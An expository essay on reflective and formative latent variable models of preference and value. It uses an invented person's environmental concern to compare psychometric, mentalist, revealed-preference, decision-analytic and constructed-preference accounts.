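# Reflective and formative latent variable models of preference and value

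## Latent variables, their indicators and the question about preference

A latent variable model is a statistical model that relates quantities researchers can observe to a quantity they cannot. For example, psychologists cannot observe a person's intelligence directly, so they infer it from answers to test questions. The answers are the indicators, intelligence is the latent variable, and the model assumes a relationship between them.

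Latent variable models go back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence tests, in which he took intelligence to be a cause of the scores. As Bollen and Bauldry (2011) recount in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, later researchers mostly kept that assumption without stating it, until the sociologist Hubert Blalock distinguished in the 1960s between indicators that a latent variable causes and indicators that cause it. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, now call a model reflective if the latent variable causes its indicators, and formative if the indicators determine the latent variable, either by causing it or by being its components.

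Researchers face the same choice of model when they study what people want. A preference is a ranking of options, as when someone would rather pay more for electricity than live near a coal plant. A value is a more general and lasting concern that is relevant to many such rankings. Researchers learn about both from choices, payments and survey answers, but they disagree about whether a preference causes those observations or is only a combination of them.

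### Mara and her four indicators

Mara, an invented person, cares to some degree about the environment. Four indicators are relevant to how much she cares: the money she gave to environmental groups last year, her vote (scored by the strength of her chosen party's environmental programme), the share of her household waste she recycles, and her survey rating of her own concern on a scale from 0 to 10.

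Some psychologists treat an attitude as a hidden attribute that shows in what people say and do. *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* describes a research tradition in which a person's level of environmental attitude shows in energy-saving laundry habits, green votes and professed concern. Researchers in that tradition order behaviours by difficulty, from recycling glass to cycling to work to doing without a car. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries Derived From Atheoretically Compiled Opinions* likewise treats people's opinions and reported behaviour as signs of the attitude. Other researchers infer less from the same measurements. *Measuring Pro-Environmental Behavior* points out that one can take a recycling rate as a sign of something lasting in the person, or simply as a fact about recycling in a particular setting.

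We can compare Mara's indicators by measuring each in standard deviations above or below the average for adults in her town. Suppose she scores 1.1 on donations, 0.9 on her vote, −0.2 on recycling and 1.0 on the survey.

### The two equations

The reflective model has one equation for each indicator:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here the score xᵢ on indicator i equals the latent variable η times a loading λᵢ, plus an error εᵢ. The loading is the expected difference in the indicator between two people who differ by one unit on the latent variable. The error includes everything else that affects that indicator, and in the standard model it is independent of the latent variable and of the other errors. So once the latent variable is known, no indicator provides any further information about another. This condition is called mediation or, in psychometrics, local independence.

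Suppose that Mara's true level of concern is 1, and that the loadings are 0.6 for donations, 0.7 for the vote, 0.4 for recycling and 0.8 for the survey. Her expected recycling score is then 0.4. She scores −0.2, so the error is −0.6, and the reason may be that her building has no paper bin. On the reflective reading, the missing bin makes her recycling score misleading evidence of her concern but doesn't change the concern itself.

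Dominance is the textbook example of a reflective variable. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, imagine a questionnaire that asks people whether they would like a job with power over others, whether they would make a good military leader and whether they try to control those around them. Dominance makes people more inclined to say yes. The article also cautions that researchers usually estimate loadings by comparing many people at one time, so the loadings describe differences between people. Such a loading does not by itself show what would happen within Mara if her concern grew.

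The formative model turns the equation round:

η = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + ζ

The latent variable is now a weighted sum of the indicators plus a disturbance, ζ, which stands for whatever else determines the latent variable. Some formative models leave out the disturbance, and the choice matters a good deal. Borsboom and colleagues give socioeconomic status as the standard example, with income, education and neighbourhood as its indicators. A rise in salary raises a person's status, rather than resulting from an earlier rise in status.

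If each of Mara's four indicators has a weight of a quarter and the disturbance is omitted, her concern is exactly 0.7. The missing paper bin lowers this value, and there is no separate, truer value that its absence hides.

However, a model that uses a weighted sum is not necessarily formative. Researchers who hold a reflective theory also combine indicators into a score to estimate the latent variable. With the loadings above, and assuming normal distributions, the best estimate of Mara's concern is a weighted sum of about 0.98. The survey answer counts most and recycling counts very little. Unlike the 0.7, this figure could be wrong, because it estimates a true level of concern.

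### Causes and components

The word "formative" is used both for indicators that cause a variable and for indicators that are parts of it, though these relations have little in common. Time since eating is an indicator of hunger and plainly causes it. But hunger is a distinct state, and a person with a fever may eat nothing all day and not be hungry, so an account of hunger needs a disturbance term. Population change, by contrast, necessarily equals births minus deaths plus net migration, because those are its parts. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, a philosophical paper on this kind of measurement, calls this relation an accounting identity. It traces some of the confusion between the two relations to the sociologist Robert Hauser, who in 1972 listed population change among cases where the measures cause the thing measured.

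From here on, "composite" means a variable, like population change, that is just a combination of its indicators. A "causal indicator" is an indicator that helps cause a distinct state, as time since eating helps cause hunger.

Bollen and Bauldry add that, in practice, the coefficient on a causal indicator should stay roughly the same whichever consequence of the latent variable a researcher studies, because it describes an effect in the world. The weights in a composite are a matter of convenience and may change with the purpose. Weighting income and education to predict life expectancy, for example, may well produce a different "socioeconomic status" from weighting them to predict happiness. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* argues that this is harmless so long as researchers state what they have tailored the composite to predict, but doubts that this defence works for socioeconomic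 status, since no single purpose stands out.

A latent variable can have both causal and reflective indicators. Bollen and Bauldry give an example using survey data on 483 Americans, where the latent variable is how healthy people perceive themselves to be. A stay in hospital plausibly changes that perception, and a person's rating of their own health plausibly results from it. Mara's case could also be mixed. Perhaps she began to sort her rubbish because the city told her to, came to care about waste by doing so, and now votes accordingly.

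A variable's name also does not determine which kind of measurement model it belongs in. Bollen and Bauldry treat income and education as causes of socioeconomic status, while *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* treats them as its components. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, allows three interpretations. Status may be a social position reflected in income and schooling, a position that income and schooling bring about, or an index of resources that someone has chosen to compute. These are claims about different things under one label, and "how much Mara cares about the environment" can be read in the same three ways.

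### What the models predict

Correlation between indicators is the easiest difference to look for. In a reflective model, two indicators vary together because the same variable drives both. It follows from the equations that the covariance of indicators i and j is λᵢλⱼ times the variance of η. If all variables are measured in standard deviations, the loadings above imply a correlation across Mara's town of 0.56 between votes and survey answers (0.7 × 0.8) and of 0.24 between donations and recycling (0.6 × 0.4). Neither kind of formative model implies that its indicators correlate. Population change is the sum of births and migration whether the two rise together, move in opposite directions or are unrelated.

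Correlations among indicators are better evidence against a reflective model than for one. If recycling were unrelated to the other three indicators, it would be hard to keep calling it an effect of the same concern. But strong correlations are compatible with any of the models, since income and education go together however status is modelled. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, recall a study of 490 parolees that used nine yes-or-no facts, such as having a high school diploma and no history of opiate use, as signs of a latent ability to complete parole. Despite some unstable items, the data fitted a standard reflective model overall, even though an ability to complete parole did not cause anyone to have a diploma.

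Dropping an indicator also has different consequences in each model. In the reflective model, with Mara's loadings and normal distributions, all four indicators together leave about 22 per cent of the variance in concern unaccounted for. Without recycling the figure is 23 per cent, and without the survey answer it is 37. The estimate becomes less precise, noticeably so without the survey answer, but it is still an estimate of the same thing. If Mara's concern is a composite, leaving out recycling replaces it with another quantity. Her equally weighted score goes from 0.7 to 1.0, and neither number is more accurate because they measure different things. In the same way, births minus deaths is the exact value of a different quantity from population change, not a rough estimate of it. Dropping a causal indicator falls between these cases. Hunger is the same whether or not a researcher records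 the time of the last meal, but the omission moves a real cause into the disturbance term. If the omitted cause is correlated with others in the model, leaving it out also distorts their coefficients.

The models differ most when someone changes one indicator from outside. Suppose the city fines households that do not recycle, and Mara's recycling rises by a standard deviation. If the reflective model is right, her concern stays at 1 and her donations and vote do not change, although an observer who had not heard of the fine would now estimate her concern as higher. If her concern is an equally weighted composite, it immediately rises by exactly 0.25, because recycling is part of the calculation. Stenner and colleagues make the same point about socioeconomic status, which rises when a person finishes college even if their job, income and address stay the same. If recycling is a causal indicator,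 Mara's concern may rise, perhaps slowly, and any indicators that are effects of her concern should then rise too.

We can also imagine changing the latent variable. Suppose a chemical spill kills the river Mara grew up beside, and her concern rises by one unit. On the reflective model, all four indicators should rise, each in proportion to its loading. For a composite, a one-unit increase is not fully specified until someone says which components rise, and the choice can matter a great deal. The stock example in the literature on causation is total cholesterol, which adds together two components with different effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which component rose.

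Most data on preferences are observational, so statistical tests of the reflective and formative models need more than a good fit.

### Mentalism and behaviourism

Economists and philosophers have argued over much the same question in different terms. Mentalism about preference is the view that preferences are mental states that explain choices. A mentalist holds that Mara donates and votes as she does partly because she cares about the environment, and that her caring is real even though it can't be observed directly. Behaviourism is the view that preferences are only patterns in choices, or summaries of them. For a behaviourist, saying that Mara cares about the environment redescribes what she does in a form that may be useful for prediction.

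Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* and compare preferences with electrons, which physicists accept on indirect evidence. The comparison suggests a first mapping, in which mentalism goes with the reflective model and behaviourism with the composite. One reason for this mapping is Borsboom and colleagues' argument that the reflective model makes sense only if the latent variable exists independently of the measurements, since otherwise there would be nothing for an estimate to be wrong about. They argue that a formative model does not require this commitment.

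The mapping is provisional, because the two distinctions do not coincide. A causal-indicator model is called formative, but it posits a distinct state with its own causes, so a mentalist could accept it. A mentalist could also hold that Mara's concern for the environment is a composite of several mental states, such as a love of rivers, a fear of floods and a dislike of waste, with no single concern behind them. Dietrich and List distinguish the thesis that choices are the only admissible evidence about preferences from the thesis that there is nothing to preferences except choices. An economist can accept the first thesis without being a behaviourist, because she can still believe that choices reveal a mental state that causes them.

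### Why redundancy matters

Two observers of Mara's town might predict the same donations and votes equally well with different variables. Ana uses environmental concern, while Ben uses variables of his own. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when Ana can be certain that her concept is recoverable from Ben's, whether the two are people from different cultures or a human being and an AI system. Their answer depends on redundancy, which roughly means that the latent variable can be worked out from separate parts of the data, each taken alone. Redundancy is needed because Ben could explain the link between donations and votes by using the donation figure itself as his variable, and still predict as well as Ana. If donations alone do not determine a person's concern, Ana's concept cannot be recovered from Ben's variable, even though they agree on every prediction. A composite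 seems unlikely to meet this requirement, since the number of births in a country, for example, does not reveal its population change. Each indicator of a reflective latent variable at least carries some information about it, but perhaps not much. With a loading of 0.4, Mara's recycling alone would leave 84 per cent of the variance in concern unexplained.

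## The case that preferences cause the choices and reports we observe

On the reflective reading, Mara already cares about the environment to some degree when she opens a donation form, and how much she cares partly explains the amount she enters. People ordinarily talk about wanting things this way. Psychometrics, economics and a recent theory of how people learn their own values each offer reasons to take this talk literally, though they do not all support the same conclusion.

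### The argument from psychological measurement

Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three senses of "latent variable". In the formal sense, it is a symbol, the η in Mara's equations. Whatever follows from the equations follows by mathematics alone, so we learn nothing about Mara from the symbol itself. In the operational sense, it is a number that researchers compute from data, usually a weighted sum such as Mara's 0.98. This number is not latent, since anyone with her four scores can work it out.

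Researchers connect the two by calling the number an estimate. They compute 0.98 to find out how much Mara cares, so they also need an ontological sense of the term, an account of what the Greek letter stands for in the world. A realist says it stands for something that exists whether or not anyone measures it. A constructivist says it stands for a product of the human mind. An operationalist says there is only the weighted sum.

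Mara's weighted sum score did not exist until she had donated, voted, recycled and filled in the survey, so it cannot underlie any of those actions. If a latent variable were just a weighted sum score, as the operationalist holds, the textbook claim that a latent variable underlies people's answers would be absurd.

An operationalist may reply that textbooks speak loosely, but Borsboom and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. Operationalism identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it, so different procedures measure different things. On this view, a test with questions a and b measures a different variable from a test with questions b and c, so a test with all three questions cannot measure a single variable. But psychologists routinely check whether one variable accounts for all the answers to a test, and an operationalist cannot state what they are checking. She also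 cannot make sense of adaptive tests, which give people different questions and place everyone on one scale.

This shows that operationalism and reflective models are incompatible, but not that operationalism is wrong about preferences, because someone who thinks Mara's concern is a composite already accepts that leaving out recycling produces a different quantity. They still need to justify their weights, however. The survey answer has the most weight in the 0.98 because the reflective model treats it as the least noisy effect of Mara's concern. Without that model, there is no obvious reason to prefer those weights to equal ones.

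The argument from error is harder to avoid. Suppose a neighbour's estimated concern is 0.58. With the loadings used earlier, the probability that the neighbour actually cares more than Mara is about 27 per cent. Reflective models are designed to yield such statements, which make sense only if Mara and the neighbour each have a true level of concern that can differ from the estimate. Borsboom and colleagues quote the psychologist Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist." They add that Bayesian statistics does not avoid this commitment, because a Bayesian's probabilities for the possible values of a quantity must sum to 1, which means she is certain that one of those values is correct.

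A constructivist could try to define a true model as one that fits the data. Borsboom and colleagues reply with two models that fit any data equally well, one with a single latent variable and one with two correlated latent variables. On that definition, assuming that one model is true is the same as assuming that the other is, so a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one. They concede that an ingenious constructivist might find a way to accept this result, and claim only that realism is the natural interpretation.

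They conclude that realism implies a reflective model. If dominance exists before people fill out a questionnaire and influences their answers, then the equations should run from dominance to the answers. If someone insisted that a real entity lies behind a formative variable such as socioeconomic status, the natural way to model it would be as one or more common causes of the indicators, which would make part of the model reflective.

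A latent variable can be real without causing all of its indicators. Hunger is real, for example, but time since eating is an indicator that causes hunger. The direction of each arrow in the model depends on how the variable is related to that indicator. To justify a reflective model, a realist about preference therefore needs the further premise that choices and reports result from preferences.

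### Choice as an effect of preference and belief

Mentalists supply that premise. In an example from Dietrich and List, Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that the café has some and the office has none. His belief represents the world, his preference motivates him to act, and he would not have gone out without both. Dietrich and List argue that such states are real by appealing to ordinary scientific practice, in which scientists provisionally accept whatever their best theories posit. The best theories of individual choice posit states that play the roles of belief and preference, so economists should provisionally accept those states too, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

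The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives a more exact account in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* and defends it against critics in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024). On his account, a preference, as economists use the concept, is a ranking of options as the person understands them, and it includes every influence on choice other than beliefs and constraints. If Mara keeps a promise that she would have enjoyed breaking, her sense of duty is part of her preference rather than something that competes with it.

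Hausman borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala to show why beliefs must be kept separate from preferences. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. An observer who sees only where they eat would attribute the same preference to both men, and would be wrong about Tony.

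In measurement terms, a choice is a noisy indicator of preference, and beliefs and constraints are part of the noise. Mara's missing paper bin is a constraint. If she believed that the city burns its sorted paper, that could reduce her recycling just as much without making her care any less.

However, the standard reflective model requires the errors on different indicators to be independent, and a single belief often affects several choices. Suppose some people in Mara's town think that environmental groups and green politicians are equally corrupt. They will donate less and be less likely to vote green than others who care just as much. The size of someone's donation will then help predict their vote even when we know how much they care, so mediation fails. To restore it, a researcher could add the belief to the model as a second latent variable, or choose indicators that depend on unrelated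 beliefs. The mentalist account therefore supports a model in which preferences cause choices, but it does not by itself support the simple model with one latent variable and independent errors.

Preferences in Hausman's sense are also narrower than Mara's concern for the environment. Her preference for giving fifty euros over keeping them has few indicators besides the gift itself, whereas her concern helps explain many such preferences. Voting is a clearer case of one state causing several choices. No single voter chooses who wins, but people vote as they do because of whom they want to win. Hausman points out that past votes help predict a vote between new candidates only to the extent that they are evidence of what the voter thinks of the new candidates' policies and personalities.

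Mentalism also explains why it is worth asking people what they want. Dietrich and List discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. No ranking of the three apples produces both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness or may have a complicated preference about apples in company, and both explanations can fit every apple choice he makes. If his preference were only the pattern in his choices, there would be no further fact about which explanation is right. A mentalist can ask him, or watch him in other situations where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

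Dietrich and List admit that the dispute has less practical content when someone's choices are perfectly consistent and involve no risk. Exactly one ranking then fits those choices, and calling it a mental state adds nothing observable in them. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* makes a related objection, that mental states defined by their roles reduce to dispositions to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. Hausman would accept part of this, because he thinks a disposition to choose an option if one believed it was available is already a mentalist preference. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, doubts that economics needs an explicit definition of preference.

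The choice of measurement model depends less on whether we call a preference a disposition or a mental state than on whether there is one or several. A reflective model assumes that Mara's donation, vote and survey answer all depend on a single state. If each depended on a separate disposition, there would be three things to measure and no common cause.

### Values as what reward signals are evidence of

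Wentworth and Lorell, who developed the theory of natural latents, start from the fact that people talk as if they could be wrong about what they value. For example, someone might say she thought she wanted a certain career until she tried it and found it dull. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), they propose that people learn about their values much as they learn about anything else, using reward as evidence. By reward they mean the brain's signals of pleasure, disgust and the like.

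The main example is a person who eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then someone tells him that escamoles are ant larvae, and he feels disgust and lowers his opinion. When he hears that they are healthy, he raises it again without any new sensation, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths. This aversion would have produced the disgust whatever he valued, so he partly discounts the disgust as evidence about his values.

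This reasoning has the form of a reflective model. Values and other causes together produce the signals, and the person works backwards from the signals to their causes. A researcher does the same when she learns about Mara's missing bin and stops reading Mara's recycling score as a sign of indifference. Choices and reports are further removed from the values than these signals are. Wentworth and Lorell call both stated and revealed preferences useful proxies for something inside the mind, but warn that the proxies break down in daily life.

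In a later essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell ask what the signals are evidence of. They describe a television showing a computer-generated video of an unfamiliar object, a "squirgle". No such object exists, but a viewer can recognise the squirgle from one scene to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch she had missed. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that the pictures are much easier to describe and predict as views of one object than as unrelated patches of colour. Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense, because many books and films are easier to predict if we treat them as depictions of one boy.

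Wentworth and Lorell think a person has values exactly to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes her reward signals. Suppose we recorded ten thousand of Mara's signals, such as pleasure at a clean river and irritation at litter. We could store the whole list, or we could store a short statement of what she values together with the exceptions. She has values in this sense if the second record is much shorter, but not if the exceptions take up almost as much space as the original list. The essay accepts that whether people's reward signals compress this way is an empirical question, and that if they don't, someone who denied that people have values would be right. Neither essay reports any measurement of how well real reward signals compress, so for now the claim rests on how naturally it fits everyday experience.

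The same standard separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If ageing or parenthood alters a person's rewards for years, separate valuations for the earlier and later periods may describe the whole record better than a single valuation, in which case her values have changed. If she discovers that she is squeamish about gaining power at other people's expense, and realises that she always would have been, she has learned about her values without changing them. A reader of the essay objected, citing rats that find salt unpleasant until they are deprived of it and rewarding afterwards, and preferred to say that the rats valued a stable internal state all along. The reply was that this description is right if it compresses the signals better than two separate valuations do.

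Interference with these signals is a harder problem. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television whose left half suddenly turns blue. The viewer concludes that the set is faulty, not that the squirgle on screen has become half a blue square. Another commenter replied that some people who take a drug say they love it, and that whether a person treats such a signal as an intrusion may depend on how she wants to see herself. If so, we can't tell from the signals alone which of them count as errors.

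### Whether a good fit shows that something is there

A compact description is evidence for values much as a good fit is evidence for a factor, the latent variable in a standard reflective model. But a model can fit well even when its latent variable corresponds to nothing real. Borsboom and colleagues report a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and Robert Wood treated the results as answers to test questions. The data fit the Rasch model perfectly. In that model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. If each person tosses ten fair coins, about one in six will get seven or more heads by chance, and could appear to have a talent for it.

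The Rasch model fits coin tosses because it predicts independent results when everyone has the same ability. A person's first five tosses don't help predict the next five, whereas Mara's survey answer does help predict her vote. The coin example therefore undermines inferences from model fit alone, but not inferences from indicators that are reliably correlated.

Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proved in 1981 that for any three yes-or-no variables with a joint distribution, there is a latent variable that makes them independent of each other once it is known. Any three yes-or-no answers from the same group of people have a joint distribution, so such a variable always exists. For example, it can be the complete record of a person's three answers. Once we know the record, no answer tells us anything more about another. Mediation holds, but this variable only restates the data and doesn't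 explain it. Mediation is therefore weak evidence of a common cause unless something restricts what the latent variable can be.

Even when a latent variable exists, a model's fit may not show whether the variable is continuous or categorical. A model with one continuous factor and a model that sorts people into two types can imply exactly the same means, variances and covariances. From those statistics alone, we could not tell whether a town's residents care about the environment to varying degrees or divide into environmentalists and everyone else. Nor could we tell the five factors of personality research from six types of person.

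Borsboom and colleagues accept all this. They treat a latent variable model as a hypothesis, which a good fit supports but does not prove. They also point out that the objection relies on a distinction between models that fit and models that are true, which a realist can draw more easily than anyone else. When rival explanations of choice fit the same data, Dietrich and List advise looking for data of another kind, and their advice applies here too. For example, finer details of how the scores are distributed might show whether people differ in their degree of concern or fall into distinct types, even though covariances cannot.

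### Reflective models with weaker commitments

Fit may not establish that a latent variable exists, but the philosopher Brian Hood (2013), in *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism*, thinks that a researcher can, up to a point, use a reflective model without believing in the variable. According to Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Hood reasons that proposing a hypothesis doesn't commit anyone to its truth. A psychologist can test whether general intelligence explains a set of scores while remaining undecided about whether it exists. She only needs to believe that evidence could in principle justify the hypothesis, since otherwise testing it would be pointless. But Hood agrees with Borsboom and colleagues that to estimate a particular person's ability, she must believe that the ability exists.

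Peterson argues that even this is too much, and that a researcher need only believe her model could be empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with the observations. He uses 1,200 answers to twelve questions about autonomy, competence and relationships at work. A common rule for deciding which questions belong to which factor keeps all twelve. Another recognised rule counts weaker loadings too, so six of the questions load on more than one factor and are dropped. Both resulting models fit acceptably, but Peterson holds that they cannot both be true. He concludes that if the data justified believing that a model is true, they would also justify believing a contradiction.

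A realist can reasonably reply that both models include the same three needs and that one uses fewer questions to measure them. The models exclude each other only if the questions define the needs, which is an operationalist assumption that a realist rejects. Even if the models were rivals, evidence that supported them equally would justify only partial confidence in each. The choice between one factor and two types would have been a better example for Peterson, because those models are incompatible accounts of what exists.

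Peterson is still right that a researcher can have a reason to choose a reflective model without settling whether the latent variable is real. The model's predictions about recycling fines and chemical spills differ from those of a composite model, so the researcher can test them and remain agnostic about whether the variable is real.

Wentworth and Lorell's model of fictional values resembles the other reflective models with weaker commitments. Values are the source of the signals in the model, but Wentworth and Lorell deny that values are a physical thing in the world. They also describe people's beliefs about their values as estimates of their actual values. Borsboom and colleagues, and Hood, say one cannot do this without believing that the thing being estimated exists. Peterson would allow it, but his researcher is undecided about causes, whereas Wentworth and Lorell firmly deny that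 values have a physical referent.

They can still explain how someone could be wrong about her preferences. Mara can be mistaken about whether a single valuation compresses her signals, and about which valuation does so best, because both are facts about those signals. Similarly, a survey can get a town's average income wrong, even though the average doesn't cause anyone's income. The argument from error therefore shows that there must be a fact that an estimate can get wrong, but it doesn't show that this fact concerns a common cause of the indicators.

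On the realist model, someone who knows all four of Mara's scores exactly can still be wrong about how much she cares. If values are instead whatever best compresses a person's reward signals, a complete record of those signals settles what her values are, except when several descriptions are equally good. The direction of dependence also differs. On this second view, when ageing permanently alters a person's rewards, her values change because her rewards have changed, much as a composite changes with its components. Her values are steadier than Mara's equally weighted score, though, because one strange signal counts as an error and does not change them.

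So the fictional account uses the equations of a reflective model, but the facts that make a statement about values true are more like those that make a statement about a composite true. For values to cause rewards in the ordinary sense, some brain state would have to carry out the valuation. The earlier essay suggests there is such a state when it describes values as a high-level cognitive structure inside the mind. If that is right, even a lifetime of reward signals could mislead a person about what she values.

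## The case that preferences are composites of choices, goods or attitudes

A formative account treats a person's preference as a composite of their choices, answers and comparisons, rather than as the cause of them. Three disciplines have developed this idea, but they combine different things. Economists who accept revealed preference theory combine choices. Decision analysts combine the separate goods that an option offers. Psychologists who think that people construct their preferences study how someone combines attitudes into an answer when a question comes up.

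### Utility as a record of choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand based on consistent choices rather than on utility as a quantity in the mind. The theory assumes that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she does not buy the other when she can still afford the first. Later economists proved that when choices meet somewhat stronger conditions, a utility function represents them, which means we can assign a number to each option so that the person always chooses the available option with the highest number.

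Suppose Mara takes the train whenever one is running, and otherwise takes the bus rather than drive. Each way of travelling gets one point for every alternative she chooses it over, so the train gets 2 points, the bus 1 and the car 0. She always takes the available option with the most points, so the points are a utility function for her choices. This function is a composite in the strict sense, because it is a sum of choices scored 0 or 1, with no disturbance term. Other numbers in the same order, such as 50, 3 and −7, represent her choices equally well.

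If Mara chose the train over the bus, the bus over the car and the car over the train, each option would get one point and no utility function would represent her choices. An economist who attributes a utility function to her therefore makes a testable claim about her behaviour without taking a position on her mind. He can also be wrong about how she ranks the bus and the car if he has never seen her choose between them. This gives a behaviourist a partial answer to the argument from error, because the mistake is about a choice she would make rather than a hidden state.

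Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* and treat "choice" and "utility maximisation" as synonyms. Their position has the advantage of covering choosers who have no single mind. A family can spend its money consistently even if no mental state belongs to the family as a whole.

The position is less attractive as an account of welfare. If a fault makes a man always choose the option he would enjoy least, his choices are consistent, so a utility function represents them, ranking his options in reverse order of enjoyment. The function describes his choices correctly, but an economist who also defines welfare by choice must conclude that the man does best for himself by picking what he enjoys least.

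A different difficulty is that choices also depend on beliefs. Hausman's diner Tony eats at Pizza Bella Napoli only because he wrongly thinks that Pizza Vesuvio is closed, so his choice seems to reveal little about his preferences until we know what he believes. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that revealed preference theorists need a limited mentalism when they describe a person's options. Tony thought he was choosing between eating at Pizza Bella Napoli and going to a closed restaurant. Thoma argues that a theorist can make this concession and still treat preferences as patterns in behaviour. If she is right, preferences can be composites of choices, but a researcher has to know what Tony thought his options were before she can record what he chose.

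A mentalist may also object that a pattern in Mara's choices cannot explain those same choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. On a unificationist view, we explain facts by bringing many of them under few patterns, whether or not the patterns are causes. For example, ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, and a single ranking determines what Mara would choose from each. This resembles Wentworth and Lorell's idea that someone has values to the extent that one valuation compresses her reward signals.

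A ranking of this kind is an unusual composite because some of its parts determine others. If Mara consistently ranks the train above the bus and the bus above the car, we can infer that she would take the train over the car. We can't infer the number of deaths in a country from the number of births in this way.

### Value as a sum of goods

Decision analysts use a composite when they help people with complicated choices. In the standard method, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in the 1970s, the simplest formula for the value of an option a is:

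V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here v₁(a) is the option's score on the first attribute and w₁ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose Mara is comparing two flats on rent, quiet and closeness to the river, and scores each attribute from 0 for the worst flat on the market to 100 for the best. Her weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Her current flat scores 80, 40 and 20, which gives it a value of 56. A flat by the river scores 40, 70 and 100, which gives it a value of 61. If her weights were 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, her current flat would have the higher value, 61 compared with 56.5.

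A weight represents how much an improvement from worst to best on one attribute matters to Mara, compared with such an improvement on the others. The simple sum is appropriate only if her trade-offs between two attributes do not depend on the other attributes. If she wanted quiet only in a flat near the river, the analyst would need a different formula.

This account fits choices like Mara's. She has to combine the attributes somehow, since she can't get the price of one flat with the view of the other. A sociologist who distrusts socioeconomic status, by contrast, can drop it and study income and education separately. The account also doesn't require quiet flats to be cheap or close to the river, so we have no reason to look for a common cause of the attributes.

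Once the weights are fixed, a flat's value is strictly a composite of its scores. This composite describes a flat from Mara's point of view, whereas the earlier composite of her donations, vote, recycling and survey answer describes Mara. Here the weights describe her, and they are not sums of anything she has done. An analyst can ask her for the weights or infer them from her past choices. If he infers them, he usually assumes that she tends to choose whatever has the higher value for her, with some error. His model is then formative where goods make up value and reflective where value affects choice, and a mentalist could accept the whole model.

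### Answers assembled on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran experiments on preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Lichtenstein, Slovic and others came to think that people often have no stored answer to an unfamiliar question about what they prefer, so they put one together from whatever the question brings to mind. The way the question is asked affects what they emphasise.

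For example, suppose Mara has never thought about whether the coal plant upstream should close. Two of her attitudes are relevant: her love of the river, which counts 1.2 in favour, and her worry about money, which counts 0.5 against. If she is asked how much she would pay for the closure, she thinks equally about both, so the weights are 0.5 each and her support is 0.35. If she is asked how important the closure is, she thinks mostly about the river, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and her support is 1.03. She had no preference before she was asked, so neither answer misreports one.

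Mara's attitudes are causal indicators of her judgement, just as time since eating is a causal indicator of hunger. They exist before her answer and are distinct from it, and a headline she read that morning could change the answer without changing either attitude. Her judgement therefore only resembles a composite whose weights depend on the question. Once she has formed the judgement, it may have effects of its own, since she may remember it and vote accordingly.

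Evidence that people construct their answers also does not establish what the attitudes are. Mara's love of the river might be a lasting state that influences many of her answers, in which case a reflective model would suit it. People might construct their preferences when a question is unfamiliar and still have stable preferences about familiar things, or stable values from which they construct the rest.

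### Are formative variables legitimate?

Researchers combine attitudes into indices of values, such as the political scientist Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values. Methodologists disagree about whether such variables belong in science. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, concluded that researchers should use reflective measures whenever possible. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, concluded that they should abandon formative models altogether.

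One of Edwards's complaints is that a variable formed from three separate ratings is as ambiguous as a survey question that asks for one rating of several things, such as an employee's work on assigned tasks, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues. Survey designers avoid such questions because nobody can tell which of the things a low rating refers to. But a researcher who computes a composite still has the three ratings and can see which one is low. The complaint is more serious when she publishes only the total, or treats it as a single thing with effects of its own.

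He also argues that if indicators are parts of a variable, they can't cause it, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. This is right about composites, but it does not apply to constructed preference, where the attitudes are distinct from the judgement.

Another objection is that formative models treat their indicators as free of error, although people misremember their incomes and presumably their donations too. Edwards suggests measuring each component reflectively, with several indicators if possible, and then letting the components influence the overall variable. Kruasom makes the compatible point that a composite can be an exact sum of unreliable numbers. Error in the indicators is therefore a reason to measure a composite's parts better, but it doesn't show that the composite has no parts. If Mara's overall support for closing the plant depends on her love of the river and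 her worry about money, a researcher could measure both attitudes reflectively without assuming that they have a common cause.

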